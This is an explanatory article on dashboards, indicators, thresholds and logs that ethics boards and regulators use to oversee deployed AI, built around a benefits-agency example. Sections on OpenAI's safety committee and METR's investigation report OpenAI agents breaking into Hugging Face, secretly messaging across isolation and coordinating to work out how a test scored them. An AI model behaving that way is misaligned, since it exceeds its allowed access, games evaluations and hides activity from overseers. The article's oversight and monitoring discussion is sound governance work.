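# Monitoring dashboards for AI oversight by ethics boards and regulators

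## Who oversees AI systems and what a monitoring dashboard is

A monitoring dashboard is a regularly updated display of selected facts about a system in use, made to support decisions. An oversight body is an ethics board or regulator that can question, restrict or stop an AI system it does not run. Unlike pilots and power-station operators, who read such displays about machines they control, members of an oversight body seldom use the system directly and see it mostly through figures that someone else prepares. The system also keeps changing after they have approved it.

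Suppose a public benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month and uses a model to select 500 of them for investigation. Investigators find a real error in 200 of the 500, so the other 300 claimants are investigated unnecessarily. The agency's ethics board approved the model before launch and meets every three months, so the model selects about 1,500 claims between meetings. With a dashboard, the board can check during that time whether its reasons for approving the model still hold.

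### The overseers

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Most such boards can only advise. A company can make its board a separate legal entity and bind itself by contract to follow the board's decisions, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to want that. Employees on an internal board can more easily find out what is going on, but management can dissolve the board at will. An outside board is more independent, though it has to rely on public information and whatever the company chooses to share.

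Boards also meet rarely. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, held two official meetings a year with its AI ethics board. Google planned four meetings a year for its external advisory council but shut it down a week after announcing it, amid protests over some members. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, convenes once a year and in emergencies, though its members also work on cases part-time.

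In hospitals, the equivalent body is an AI governance committee. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026), a systematic review, recommends that it include data scientists, developers, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and patients. The committee's main decision comes before a system goes live. Under the framework in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026), it approves the system's intended use, eligible patients and prohibited uses, and decides which measures staff will monitor and how often the committee will review them. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on the same matters. According to the law firm Katten, the guidance calls for periodic updates to a hospital's governing body on AI use, outcomes and possible adverse events. To comply, hospitals will need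 monitoring dashboards and probably substantial new spending, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification.

A sector regulator has legal powers over everyone in its field. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market a medical device that contains AI. Sector regulators mostly act when a company applies for something or when something goes wrong, rather than at set meetings. Consumer-protection and law-enforcement bodies can also intervene. After AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries, and California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues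 (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who look only at how the models behaved will miss the management decisions behind that behaviour. A dashboard creates the same problem if it shows what a model did but not who changed it and when.

In the European Union, market surveillance authorities check products already on sale, from toys to machinery, and the EU's AI Act extends their work to AI. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the software firm is the provider and the benefits agency is the deployer. The Act designates some systems as high-risk because they can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, so the agency's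 model may well be one. The authority can demand a high-risk system's technical documentation and the data used to train and test it, and can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. It acts in response to complaints, incident reports and its own inspections. The Act also requires providers to keep monitoring the systems they have sold.

### From log to threshold

Every figure on a dashboard starts with a log, an automatic record of a single event that includes the time, the input and the output. The agency's software writes one log when the model scores a claim and another when an investigator overrules the model. A trace links a claim's logs in order, so a reviewer can follow the claim from the day it arrived to the final decision.

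Nobody on an ethics board can read 10,000 traces a month, so analysts calculate indicators, which are defined measures followed over time. One indicator for the agency is the share of investigated claims that contain a real error. At launch the share is 200 out of 500, or 40 per cent, which the agency records as the baseline for later comparison.

A threshold is a value or pattern, set in advance, that requires someone to act. The agency and its board might agree that if the share falls below 30 per cent for any group of claimants, the agency must tell the board within five working days.

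Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. If more people start claiming because local rents have gone up, the inputs have drifted. If a recent change of address used to predict an error in a claim but no longer does, the relation has drifted, and the model will keep flagging people who have recently moved until somebody notices.

The same logs can serve several documents, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

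| | Main reader | How often | What it would hold at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations screen | Engineers | Continuously | Whether the model is running, how fast it scores claims, how many files failed to load |
| Audit | Whoever commissioned it | Once, or at long intervals | A test of the model on past claims against written principles |
| Annual report | The public and legislators | Yearly | Totals for the year and the agency's account of them |
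| Monitoring dashboard | The ethics board or regulator | Monthly, and at once when an indicator crosses a threshold | The share of real errors in each group, against the baseline, with every model update marked |

An operations screen can show only green lights while the model sends investigators after the wrong people, because nothing has broken from an engineer's point of view. Audits go deeper than a dashboard, but their findings describe the system as it was during the audit. An annual report published in January may describe a fault that began the previous February.

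### Why approval at launch is not enough

A medical model can get worse after approval even if nobody changes it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) explains that changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems or the frequency of a disease can all alter how the model behaves. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it deteriorates in one hospital or one group of patients.

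Suppose 400 of the 500 claims selected each month came in online and 100 came in on paper. At launch, investigators find real errors in 160 of the online claims and 40 of the paper ones, which is 40 per cent of each. A year later they find 180 and 20. The total is still 200 out of 500, so a board that sees only the total will conclude that nothing has changed. But the share among paper claims has halved to 20 per cent, well under the agreed threshold, and 80 paper claimants a month now face a pointless investigation, up from 60. These claimants may well be older or poorer than the people who claim online.

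Providers also change their models deliberately, sometimes often, so the system that a board approved in spring may not be the one in use by autumn. *From scanner to scalpel* (2026) describes the FDA's approach for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer specifies certain future modifications in advance, along with the methods for developing and validating them. A hospital still has to find out whether the changed product works on its own patients. Under the cardiovascular framework, each hospital would keep its own record of the version it is running and treat a new version, a new data source or a redesigned workflow as grounds for reassessment.

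People also adapt to the model. Claimants learn which answers attract an investigator. Staff who have seen the model make a few bad selections may stop taking it seriously, while staff with too many cases may accept whatever it selects. A person "in the loop" offers little protection without time to question the output, a point *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes about clinicians. The board approved the model along with people's habits around it, and those habits can change without a software update.

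### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists have worked on certifying software since the 1970s, mostly for reliability. Auditing it for ethics is more recent. In 2021 Jakob Mökander and co-authors published two papers on ethics-based auditing, a structured process for checking whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with a predefined set of principles. The second, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander and Axente, 2021), pointed to a weakness in conventional audits, which assume that the test environment sufficiently resembles the place where people will use the system. Systems that learn can also change as they interact with their surroundings. Mökander and Axente concluded that ethics-based auditing must include at least some continuous, real-time monitoring of a system's effects. They envisaged ethics-based auditing as a voluntary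 practice that goes beyond what the law requires.

Flores (2024), in *AI Sensors and Dashboards*, proposed using "AI sensors" to monitor models and a dashboard to show people the readings. Each sensor is software that continuously measures one property of a model, such as fairness or robustness. One property may need several sensors, since unfairness can enter through the raw data or appear only after an update. Flores called the proposal a "research vision" and reported no test of it. The dashboard was intended for readers such as loan applicants, who could inspect the fairness of a bank's model and give feedback that designated experts could use to adjust it. An ethics board should not adjust models, but it needs to know when to ask questions and when to halt a system. Flores also noted that people who come to take a system for granted may rarely look at its dashboard, a problem that applies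 to boards as well as loan applicants.

Guidance on AI oversight now commonly recommends continuous monitoring. *Independent Oversight*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists it among the tasks of an independent review board, alongside analysing failures and near misses. Examples of monitoring in practice are harder to find. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine clinical care and concluded that governance after deployment remains "incompletely specified".

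### Seeing and acting

In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members of Axon's ethics board wrote that they had enjoyed an "unparalleled view" of what companies were making for the police and considering making next. For a while this access had some effect, and Axon kept facial recognition out of its products. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow pilot of drones carrying Tasers. Weeks later, Axon broke its promise to consult the board and announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places. Because the board was "advisory only", the nine members could do nothing more than resign.

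The resignations had some effect, since Axon halted the drone plan, as PBS News reported. But a member can resign only once. When police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with facial recognition in December 2025, the board's former chair had to object through the press, in an Associated Press story published by the Daily Herald. A better display would not have helped this board, because it already understood the drone proposal well.

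In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board, Meta's, whose decisions bound the company. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts, as it had to in 2026 when the board ordered the removal of a deepfake video of a British politician. Meta must also respond to the board's policy recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them (Quartz, 2026). If a dashboard revealed a fault affecting thousands of posts, the board would therefore mostly be limited to recommending changes.

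OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a four-member committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments that Delaware's attorney general secured when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Under them, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Any oversight body would do well to copy that provision, because it lets the board refuse a release even when the dashboard shows no threshold crossed. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may also attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information that its directors regularly get.

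Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony. It also found that all the committee's members are part-time and that there is no public sign of any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company.

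It is much less clear what the committee saw before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. As early as May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents which should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but the team did not understand what this meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. Even a good dashboard might not have alerted the committee, because someone would first have had to decide to count messages between isolated agents.

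## Choosing what the dashboard must show

An indicator belongs on a dashboard if it helps the oversight body make a decision within its powers. Starting from those powers and working back to the data is safer than starting from the figures the software already produces, because engineers chose most of those figures for their own purposes.

### From decision to indicator

The benefits agency's board can let the model continue, restrict it, suspend it or demand information. Of the 10,000 claims a month, the model selects 400 online claims (group A) and 100 paper claims (group B) for investigation. At launch, 60 per cent of the investigations in each group (240 in group A and 60 in group B) are unfounded, meaning the claim was in order.

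The board lists its possible decisions and the question each one depends on. It then identifies the evidence that would answer each question, whether or not anyone collects that evidence yet. It defines indicators only after it has identified the evidence.

| Decision | Question | Evidence | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Does the model find enough real errors to justify the investigations? | Results of investigations, and of checks on claims the model passed over | Share of investigations that are unfounded; errors in a random sample of unselected claims |
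| Restrict | Does one group bear more of the mistakes? | The same results, split by group | Unfounded share in A and in B |
| Suspend | Are people losing money they are entitled to? | Payment records and appeal decisions | Claimants whose payments stopped during an unfounded investigation, and days until the agency restored them |
| Demand information | Has something happened that the figures cannot explain? | Version records, complaints, unfinished cases | Model changes since the last meeting; investigations with no recorded result |

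Each indicator then needs a source, an owner, a frequency and a threshold. Writing down the evidence often exposes a gap. Here, investigators never look at the 9,500 claims that the model does not flag, so nobody knows how many errors it misses. A board that started from the existing data might not have noticed this gap.

Stanford Health Care also plans its monitoring around action. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes plans that specify what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must act if it changes and what that person must do. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinics, found that monitoring was easier to act on when it came with a corrective procedure and someone able to interpret the signals. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* similarly advises public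 agencies to specify in advance which thresholds or patterns would trigger retraining or suspension.

The board can test a proposed indicator by asking what value would change its decision, and drop the indicator if none would. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 US hospitals, has a governance dashboard that tracks 260 AI tools. Beside them, it displays the number of people who died in North American hospital car parks and garages last year, which was 120. According to *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), an American Hospital Association account of a leadership meeting, the number is meant to show that risk is everywhere in healthcare and AI is not uniquely dangerous. That may be true, but the number doesn't help the committee decide whether to keep using any of the 260 tools, and displaying it encourages the committee to relax.

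Setting a threshold is a value judgement, even when it looks technical. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, make the same point about choosing measures, combining them and selecting test data. At launch the agency carries out 1.5 unfounded investigations for every real error it finds. The agreed threshold is fewer than 30 per cent real errors, which means more than about 2.3 unfounded investigations for each real error. Statistics alone cannot determine whether that is acceptable, so the board should record why it chose the number.

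### What different overseers need

An ethics board mainly wants to know who is harmed and whether the use is still justified. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains interview questions that a board could borrow, such as how the organisation determines who benefits and who is harmed, and what would make it shut the system down. A system can also lose its justification without developing a fault, and an accuracy chart would not show this. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that UW Health in Wisconsin used to predict busy days in an emergency department, so that managers could call in an extra doctor. When patient numbers rose, the hospital increased its daily staffing and retired the model because it was no longer needed.

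A regulator asks whether someone has breached a duty and whether others need a warning. If the software firm sold the same model to twelve other agencies, a fault found at one agency concerns all thirteen. The regulator therefore needs the model's version number and a list of deployers, which the agency's own board could manage without.

Regulators also have to turn legal wording into something they can measure. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, built a tool for this, intended for AI regulatory sandboxes. These are controlled environments, required by the EU's AI Act, in which an authority supervises and advises a company developing an AI system. The user describes the system and its purpose, matches the legal requirements to measures with the tool's help, and then picks tests and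 checklists from a catalogue. Results appear on a shared dashboard where the company, technical experts and the regulator can comment. The tool also keeps a tamper-proof log and generates a report.

The designers first described the concept to ten people at a technology conference, and only the technical ones really understood it. They then showed a prototype to 40 festival visitors and 60 workshop participants. It was still too technical, so they added checklists and a questionnaire about the system in the third version. People liked this version in informal discussions, but Landa-Oregi and colleagues left a proper evaluation for later. They warn that a system can meet established measures of bias without accounting for court decisions. The tool could help a regulator choose indicators early, but someone with legal judgement still has to interpret the results.

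An overseer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, faces a different difficulty because these models have no single task and so no single error rate. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals monitor capabilities that many tasks share, rather than each task separately. If a model got worse at summarising, for instance, the fault could affect both discharge letters and referral notes. For a body such as OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, the dashboard would include what a new model can do that the previous one could not, what has gone wrong in testing and use, and whether the safeguards are switched on and working. Some of these indicators are simple. For example, agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages, so a single message crosses the threshold.

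### What each kind of indicator misses

Performance indicators measure how often a system is right. The most familiar one, accuracy, misleads when what the system looks for is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. Because melanoma is rare, a program that never detected it could score about as well.

The same is true of the agency's figures. Suppose investigators check a random 200 of the 9,500 unselected claims and find errors in four. That rate of 2 per cent implies about 190 missed errors a month, with a wide margin of error. On that estimate, the model classifies 200 selected claims and 9,310 unselected ones correctly, an accuracy of 95.1 per cent. A model that selected no claims would classify 9,610 correctly, an accuracy of 96.1 per cent. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of selected claims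 that contain an error, here 200 out of 500, or 40 per cent. Recall is the share of all errors that the model finds, here 200 out of 390, or 51 per cent. Neither can be calculated until investigators finish their work. In medicine the wait can be long, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that sometimes it is not feasible to establish the right answer at all.

Errors by group show who bears the mistakes, if each person's group is recorded. Separate breakdowns by age and by sex can still hide a problem among older women. Two groups can also have the same share of unfounded investigations but be investigated at different rates. If group B files 2,000 claims a month, its 100 investigations affect 5 per cent of its claims, but if it files 1,000, they affect 10 per cent. The board therefore needs the number of claims from each group as well as the unfounded share.

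Human overrides are harder to interpret, because a low rate may mean that the model is working well or that investigators have stopped checking its output. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study at two sites of Britain's National Health Service, tracked agreement between humans and AI over time as a proxy for automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. Rising agreement is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. The agency could find out by mixing in old claims known to be in order and counting how many the investigators send on for full investigation.

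Complaints and appeals come only from people who know something went wrong and have the time and confidence to object. Some paper claimants may have neither. A rise in complaints may be good news if the agency has just made it easier to complain, so the share of appeals that succeed is worth showing too. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI in health.

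Incident counts depend on someone recognising an incident. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, gives a common definition of a patient safety event that includes anything with the potential to cause harm, so near misses count. But many AI errors look like ordinary text. At Intermountain Health, a tool summarising a nurse's note about housekeeping turning over a room reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". That error is easy to notice, but a reader might miss a wrong dose in a fluent summary. If a dashboard shows no incidents for a month, it may only mean that nobody reported any.

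Scope of use means who is using the system, on whom and for what. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends monitoring "off-label" use, meaning use outside the approved purpose, and whether staff follow the instructions. At the agency, a manager might start using the risk scores to decide which claims to pay first. Such counts cover only known uses. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that UW Health's committee could miss AI that a vendor has built into a larger product without marketing it as an algorithm.

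Measures of outcomes for people are closest to what an ethics board cares about, but they are usually the hardest to get. Gourishankar and Shalhout (2026), in *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease*, want dashboards to include disease control, avoidable emergency care and whether patients complete their follow-up. For the agency, an equivalent would be rent arrears among people it has investigated, but a housing department probably holds those records. Even with them, the agency would struggle to tell whether an investigation or a lost job caused the arrears.

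### How hospitals do it

Hospitals have the most developed routines for choosing indicators, starting with a monitoring plan written before launch. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* lists what the plan should contain, including baseline performance, the necessary data feeds, how to escalate problems, and the criteria for returning to an earlier version or retiring the system. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinician who understands the care, a data scientist and an IT professional.

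The plan also states which conditions will prompt a review between scheduled meetings. Gourishankar and Shalhout recommend at least two or three, such as a sustained decline in calibration (the match between predicted risk and actual outcomes), worsening performance in a subgroup, or a gap between predictions and outcomes after a change in workflow or population. A standing group then considers whether to recalibrate the model, redesign the workflow, contact patients or suspend use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds incidents and software updates to the triggers, and recommends judging a problem by its scale, persistence and clinical impact.

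Workload can be a trigger as well. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* discusses a model that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart, where a positive result can lead to an ultrasound scan. A threshold that suits a specialist hospital could overwhelm the scanning service in general practice, where fewer patients have the condition and so more of the alarms are false. The framework therefore counts scans per confirmed case, much as the agency counts investigations per real error.

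Some hospitals have published figures on their AI oversight. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence governance in oncology* (Stetson, Choy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in its first year, the AI committee at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre, registered and monitored 26 models, oversaw two pilots of "ambient" AI and reviewed 33 nomograms, which are scoring tools for predicting a patient's outcome. By 2022 UW Health had made ten deployments across nine applications, retired two systems and decided against deploying one. CommonSpirit's 25-member committee has rejected 17 proposed uses, AHA reports. The Mayo Clinic has more than 500 models in various stages of deployment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic’s more than 500 AI models*. No committee could discuss 500 models at every meeting, so at that scale the thresholds have to determine which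 ones it sees.

It is harder to find figures for systems that a hospital stopped because monitoring revealed a fault. Liao and colleagues use "retired" for UW Health systems that worked but were no longer needed, so those do not count. *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a more relevant case, in which Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI "navigator" meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90 per cent of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when more suitable options were available. A dashboard that showed only uptime and response speed would have missed both problems.

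Monitoring after launch is also weaker than the frameworks suggest. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions or research groups monitored their models with ad hoc methods. One hospital's chief medical informatics officer recalled that five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital first responded by checking once a year. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with careful scrutiny at the start and much less clarity eighteen months later. Money is part of the reason. IHI says that most health systems lack the staff and funding for comprehensive monitoring, and Keyes and colleagues list cost among the obstacles to their own framework. A small agency would therefore do better to maintain five indicators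 properly than to launch thirty.

### An indicator sheet for the benefits agency

The agency writes one sheet for each indicator, and the board approves it before launch. This is the sheet for unfounded investigations:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decisions it serves | Continue, restrict or suspend the model |
| Question | How many people does the agency investigate unnecessarily, and does one group bear more of this? |
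| Definition | Finished investigations in which the claim was in order, divided by all finished investigations of claims that the model selected that month |
| Meaning of "in order" | The investigator found nothing that changes what the claimant is entitled to |
| Groups | A (online) and B (paper), always shown separately as well as together |
| Source | Investigators' closing decisions, linked to the log of the model's selection |
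| Baseline | 60 per cent in each group: 240 of 400 in A, 60 of 100 in B |
| Owner | Head of claims analysis, who does not manage the investigators |
| Frequency | Monthly, with the number of unfinished investigations beside it |
| Threshold | More than 70 per cent in either group |
| Action | The agency tells the board within five working days and supplies ten case files from the affected group; the board decides whether to restrict or suspend selection in that group |
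| What it misses | Errors in unselected claims; the distress and cost of an investigation; differences within each group |
| Reasons for revising the sheet | A new model version, a change in benefit rules or a new way of claiming |

The definition needs the most care. If a misspelt street name counted as an error, investigators could make the model look better by recording trivial slips, so the sheet defines "in order" by what the claimant is owed. Unfinished cases stay out of the calculation but remain visible, because difficult investigations may take longest and their results could change the figure. Group B has only 100 investigations a month, so a change of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

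If the unfounded share in group B rose to 80 per cent, as in the earlier example, the board could stop the model from selecting paper claims but let it keep selecting online ones.

### What cannot be counted

Some people will object that the things that matter most ethically do not fit on a sheet like this. A count of sixty unfounded investigations does not show what it is like to be treated as a suspect by the office that pays your rent, which two people may experience very differently. A more philosophical version of the objection concerns one way of handling unequal errors, which is to multiply the penalty for one kind by a factor that expresses how much worse it is. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this assumes the two harms belong on a common scale, which is ethically controversial when one is a patient's death and the other is inefficiency. A dashboard can hide that assumption,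 and members may come to treat whatever is on the screen as their whole job.

The objection is right about the limits of figures, but the board still needs them. Without the split by group, nobody would know that paper claimants were faring worse, however sensitively the board listened to the few who wrote in. The better remedy is to add other kinds of evidence. Before each quarterly meeting, the board could read ten complete traces of unfounded investigations, five from each group, chosen at random so that the agency cannot pick flattering ones. It could also hear from claimants, an advice charity and an investigator. A case file may show that the agency's letter accused someone of fraud before anybody had looked at the claim, which no indicator on the sheet would pick up.

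Reading cases is feasible in large systems too. WellSpan Health, which runs nine hospitals, has an AI assistant that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. AHA reports that people review every interaction before the assistant gets more autonomy. Few ethics boards could review every interaction, but they can read a sample.

Testimony has weaknesses too. Ten case files cannot establish how common a problem is, and the people most afraid of the agency are the least likely to testify. A moving story may concern a fault that the agency fixed months ago. The board should therefore use cases to decide what to ask, then request figures that show how widespread the problem is. It also needs the power to act on a single case when no threshold has been crossed, because one case can reveal something that should never happen to anyone.

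Neither figures nor testimony can settle whether a public agency should use a model at all to decide whom to suspect. The board has to answer that question by argument, and it should write down its reasons so that later members can tell which reasons depended on the figures.

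## Recording behaviour over time and telling change from chance

If the benefits agency did not log which version of the model scored a claim in March, no analyst can find out in September. The monthly figures will also rise and fall even when the system has not changed, because different people claim each month. The board therefore needs a reliable record and a way to tell a real change from chance.

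### What goes into a log entry

For each claim that the model scores, the benefits agency could record eight things:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number | 48213 | Which events belong to the same case |
| Time | 4 March, 09:14 | The order of events |
| System version | Model 2.1 | Whether an update came before a change in the results |
| Settings | Select any score of 0.81 or more | Whether the agency moved the cut-off |
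| Input reference | Pointer to the claim as it stood that morning; paper | What data the model received, and the claimant's group |
| Output | Score 0.86, selected | What the model recommended |
| Human action | Investigator 17 opened a case | Whether anyone disagreed with the model |
| Later outcome | 22 May: claim in order | Whether the selection was justified |

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in a company's compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks for a similar set of fields, including the operator's identity. It also flags logs that aren't properly linked to the system version, because nobody can reproduce the result without that link. Settings are easier to forget than the version. The agency could lower the cut-off score and send investigators to a different set of people without any change in the provider's version number.

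The human action and the outcome come days or months after the score, so the agency should add them as new entries under the same claim number and leave the original entry unchanged. For *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), Sanderson, Lu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO about how they put ethical principles into practice. One described a team that chose a different option from the one the system suggested. The team could judge its choice only because it had recorded the suggestion, the decision and the result.

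In the trace for claim 48213, the model selects the claim on 4 March, an investigator opens a case two days later, and the agency stops the claimant's payments on 9 March. On 22 May the investigator finds the claim valid, and payments resume on 29 May. A table of scores would record one wrong selection, but the trace also shows that the claimant went 81 days without payments.

### When the system is an agent

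An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using other software. Suppose the agency adds one that collects documents for investigators. Its log must record every tool call (a request to other software, such as a property register) with the full request and reply, every message the agent sends or receives, and every task it delegates to another agent. Each entry should include the number of the entry that led to it. Otherwise a reviewer may see forty actions by three agents and be unable to tell which agent asked for what.

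According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), OWASP, a non-profit that writes software security standards, wants logs of important actions to include who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what result. Components from other companies need the same logging. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that developers ask whether their logs record each call to an outside model, the response and the model version that produced it. If the agency's software passes claimants' letters to another company's language model, that company may update the model without the agency noticing.

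Even a complete list of steps may not reveal which one caused the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with an invented chain of four steps, two of which have no effect on the result. The other two are a retrieval, which fetches a piece of information, and a tool call, which acts on that information nine times out of ten and does the opposite the tenth time. An obvious way to test a step is to let the agent choose again at that step and rerun everything after it. On this chain, that test gives an irrelevant first step exactly the same score as the retrieval, because rerunning from the first step also makes the retrieval choose again at random.

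If the original random choices were recorded, reusing them for the later steps solves most of this problem, and the irrelevant steps then score zero. The retrieval also scores zero on about one run in ten, because its two effects on the result cancel out, so a zero doesn't prove that a step was harmless. Mahale had no live system to test the method on, and real agents may behave differently. Still, an agency that will have to explain an agent's decisions to claimants should ask the provider before buying whether the logs allow a rerun.

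### Sampling, retention and privacy

At 10,000 claims a month, the agency can afford to log every one. Operators of busier systems may want to save money by logging only a sample, which *ComplianceAtlas* treats as a gap. If the agency logged one claim in ten, it would have records of about ten investigated paper claims a month. With so few, even a month in which all ten investigations were unfounded would fall within the usual limits for chance variation. If a claimant outside the sample appealed, there would also be no record of what the model had done. It is better to log every claim and have people read a sample.

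The AI Act's minimum retention period for these logs is six months, which is too short for the agency. Suppose the model selects a claim in January, the investigator finishes in April and the claimant's appeal comes up in September. The agency could have deleted the log in July. It would do better to keep full logs until every possible appeal is over, and to keep monthly totals for each group indefinitely.

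These logs concern people's income, health and housing, so keeping them longer creates its own risk. Logging an input reference helps, because the claim is stored elsewhere and an analyst can calculate the unfounded share without opening the claim. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* recommends defining who may read, search or export the logs. Board members who read complete traces can work from copies without names. Investigators deserve some protection too, because if managers rank staff by how often they overrule the model, staff may stop overruling it, which would make the override figures useless.

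### Protection against tampering

One of the CSIRO interviewees wanted an "immutable log", where people can add entries but not change existing ones, so that nobody could tamper with the evidence after something went wrong. A common way to build one is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Altering an old entry changes its code, so the codes after it no longer match. An insider could recalculate the codes to hide the change, so someone outside the agency should hold a copy of the latest code. The agency could send it to the board every week.

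An immutable log makes it hard to delete personal data when the law requires it. Storing the claims outside the log, where they can be deleted, avoids most of this conflict.

### The ethical black box and the logging standards

The "ethical black box" applies the idea of an aircraft's flight recorder to AI. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a component that continuously records sensor data, the system's internal state, its decisions, the behaviour of the system and its operator, and the effects. In a self-driving car, for example, it would record what the driver and the software did, so that investigators could work out why an accident or near miss happened. Lu and colleagues list privacy as the main drawback. They found the idea in a review of published designs and did not test it.

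The analogy with aircraft has a weakness. Investigators open a flight recorder because they know the plane has crashed, whereas an unfounded investigation at the benefits agency looks like ordinary work. A black box would help the agency explain a known failure, but the agency would need indicators calculated from the same record to detect one.

Two standards for AI logging are in draft. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers which events should trigger a log entry. The contents list in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German standards body's edition of the draft, includes software errors, unusual inputs, suspected bias, model drift and human oversight. It also separates required from recommended information and has a section on third-party access. The draft of the European standard, prEN 18229-1, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) adds events that may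 indicate a substantial modification of the system, events for monitoring it after sale, and continual reassessment of which events to log.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European standard adapts it to the AI Act. Neither was final in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard, about six months before the Act's logging duties begin for systems like the agency's. Until then, an agency buying a system can use the drafts' headings as a contract checklist.

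### What METR learned from OpenAI's records

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outsiders can learn from detailed records, and how much gaps in those records hinder them. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

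The researchers traced the messages to the agents that wrote and read them and found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the exchange. They could also see roughly when each agent joined and how the agents divided the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that led back to a single coordinating agent. The researchers needed the agents' written reasoning, not just a count of messages, to conclude that the main aim was to find out how an automated test was scoring them.

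METR also tested whether the record was complete. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that their set of agents accounted for well over 95 per cent of the messages, but that gaps in the transcripts reduced the recorded activity to a little over 90 per cent. The agency's board could similarly pick 100 investigated claims from the payments office's files and check how many appear in the model's logs.

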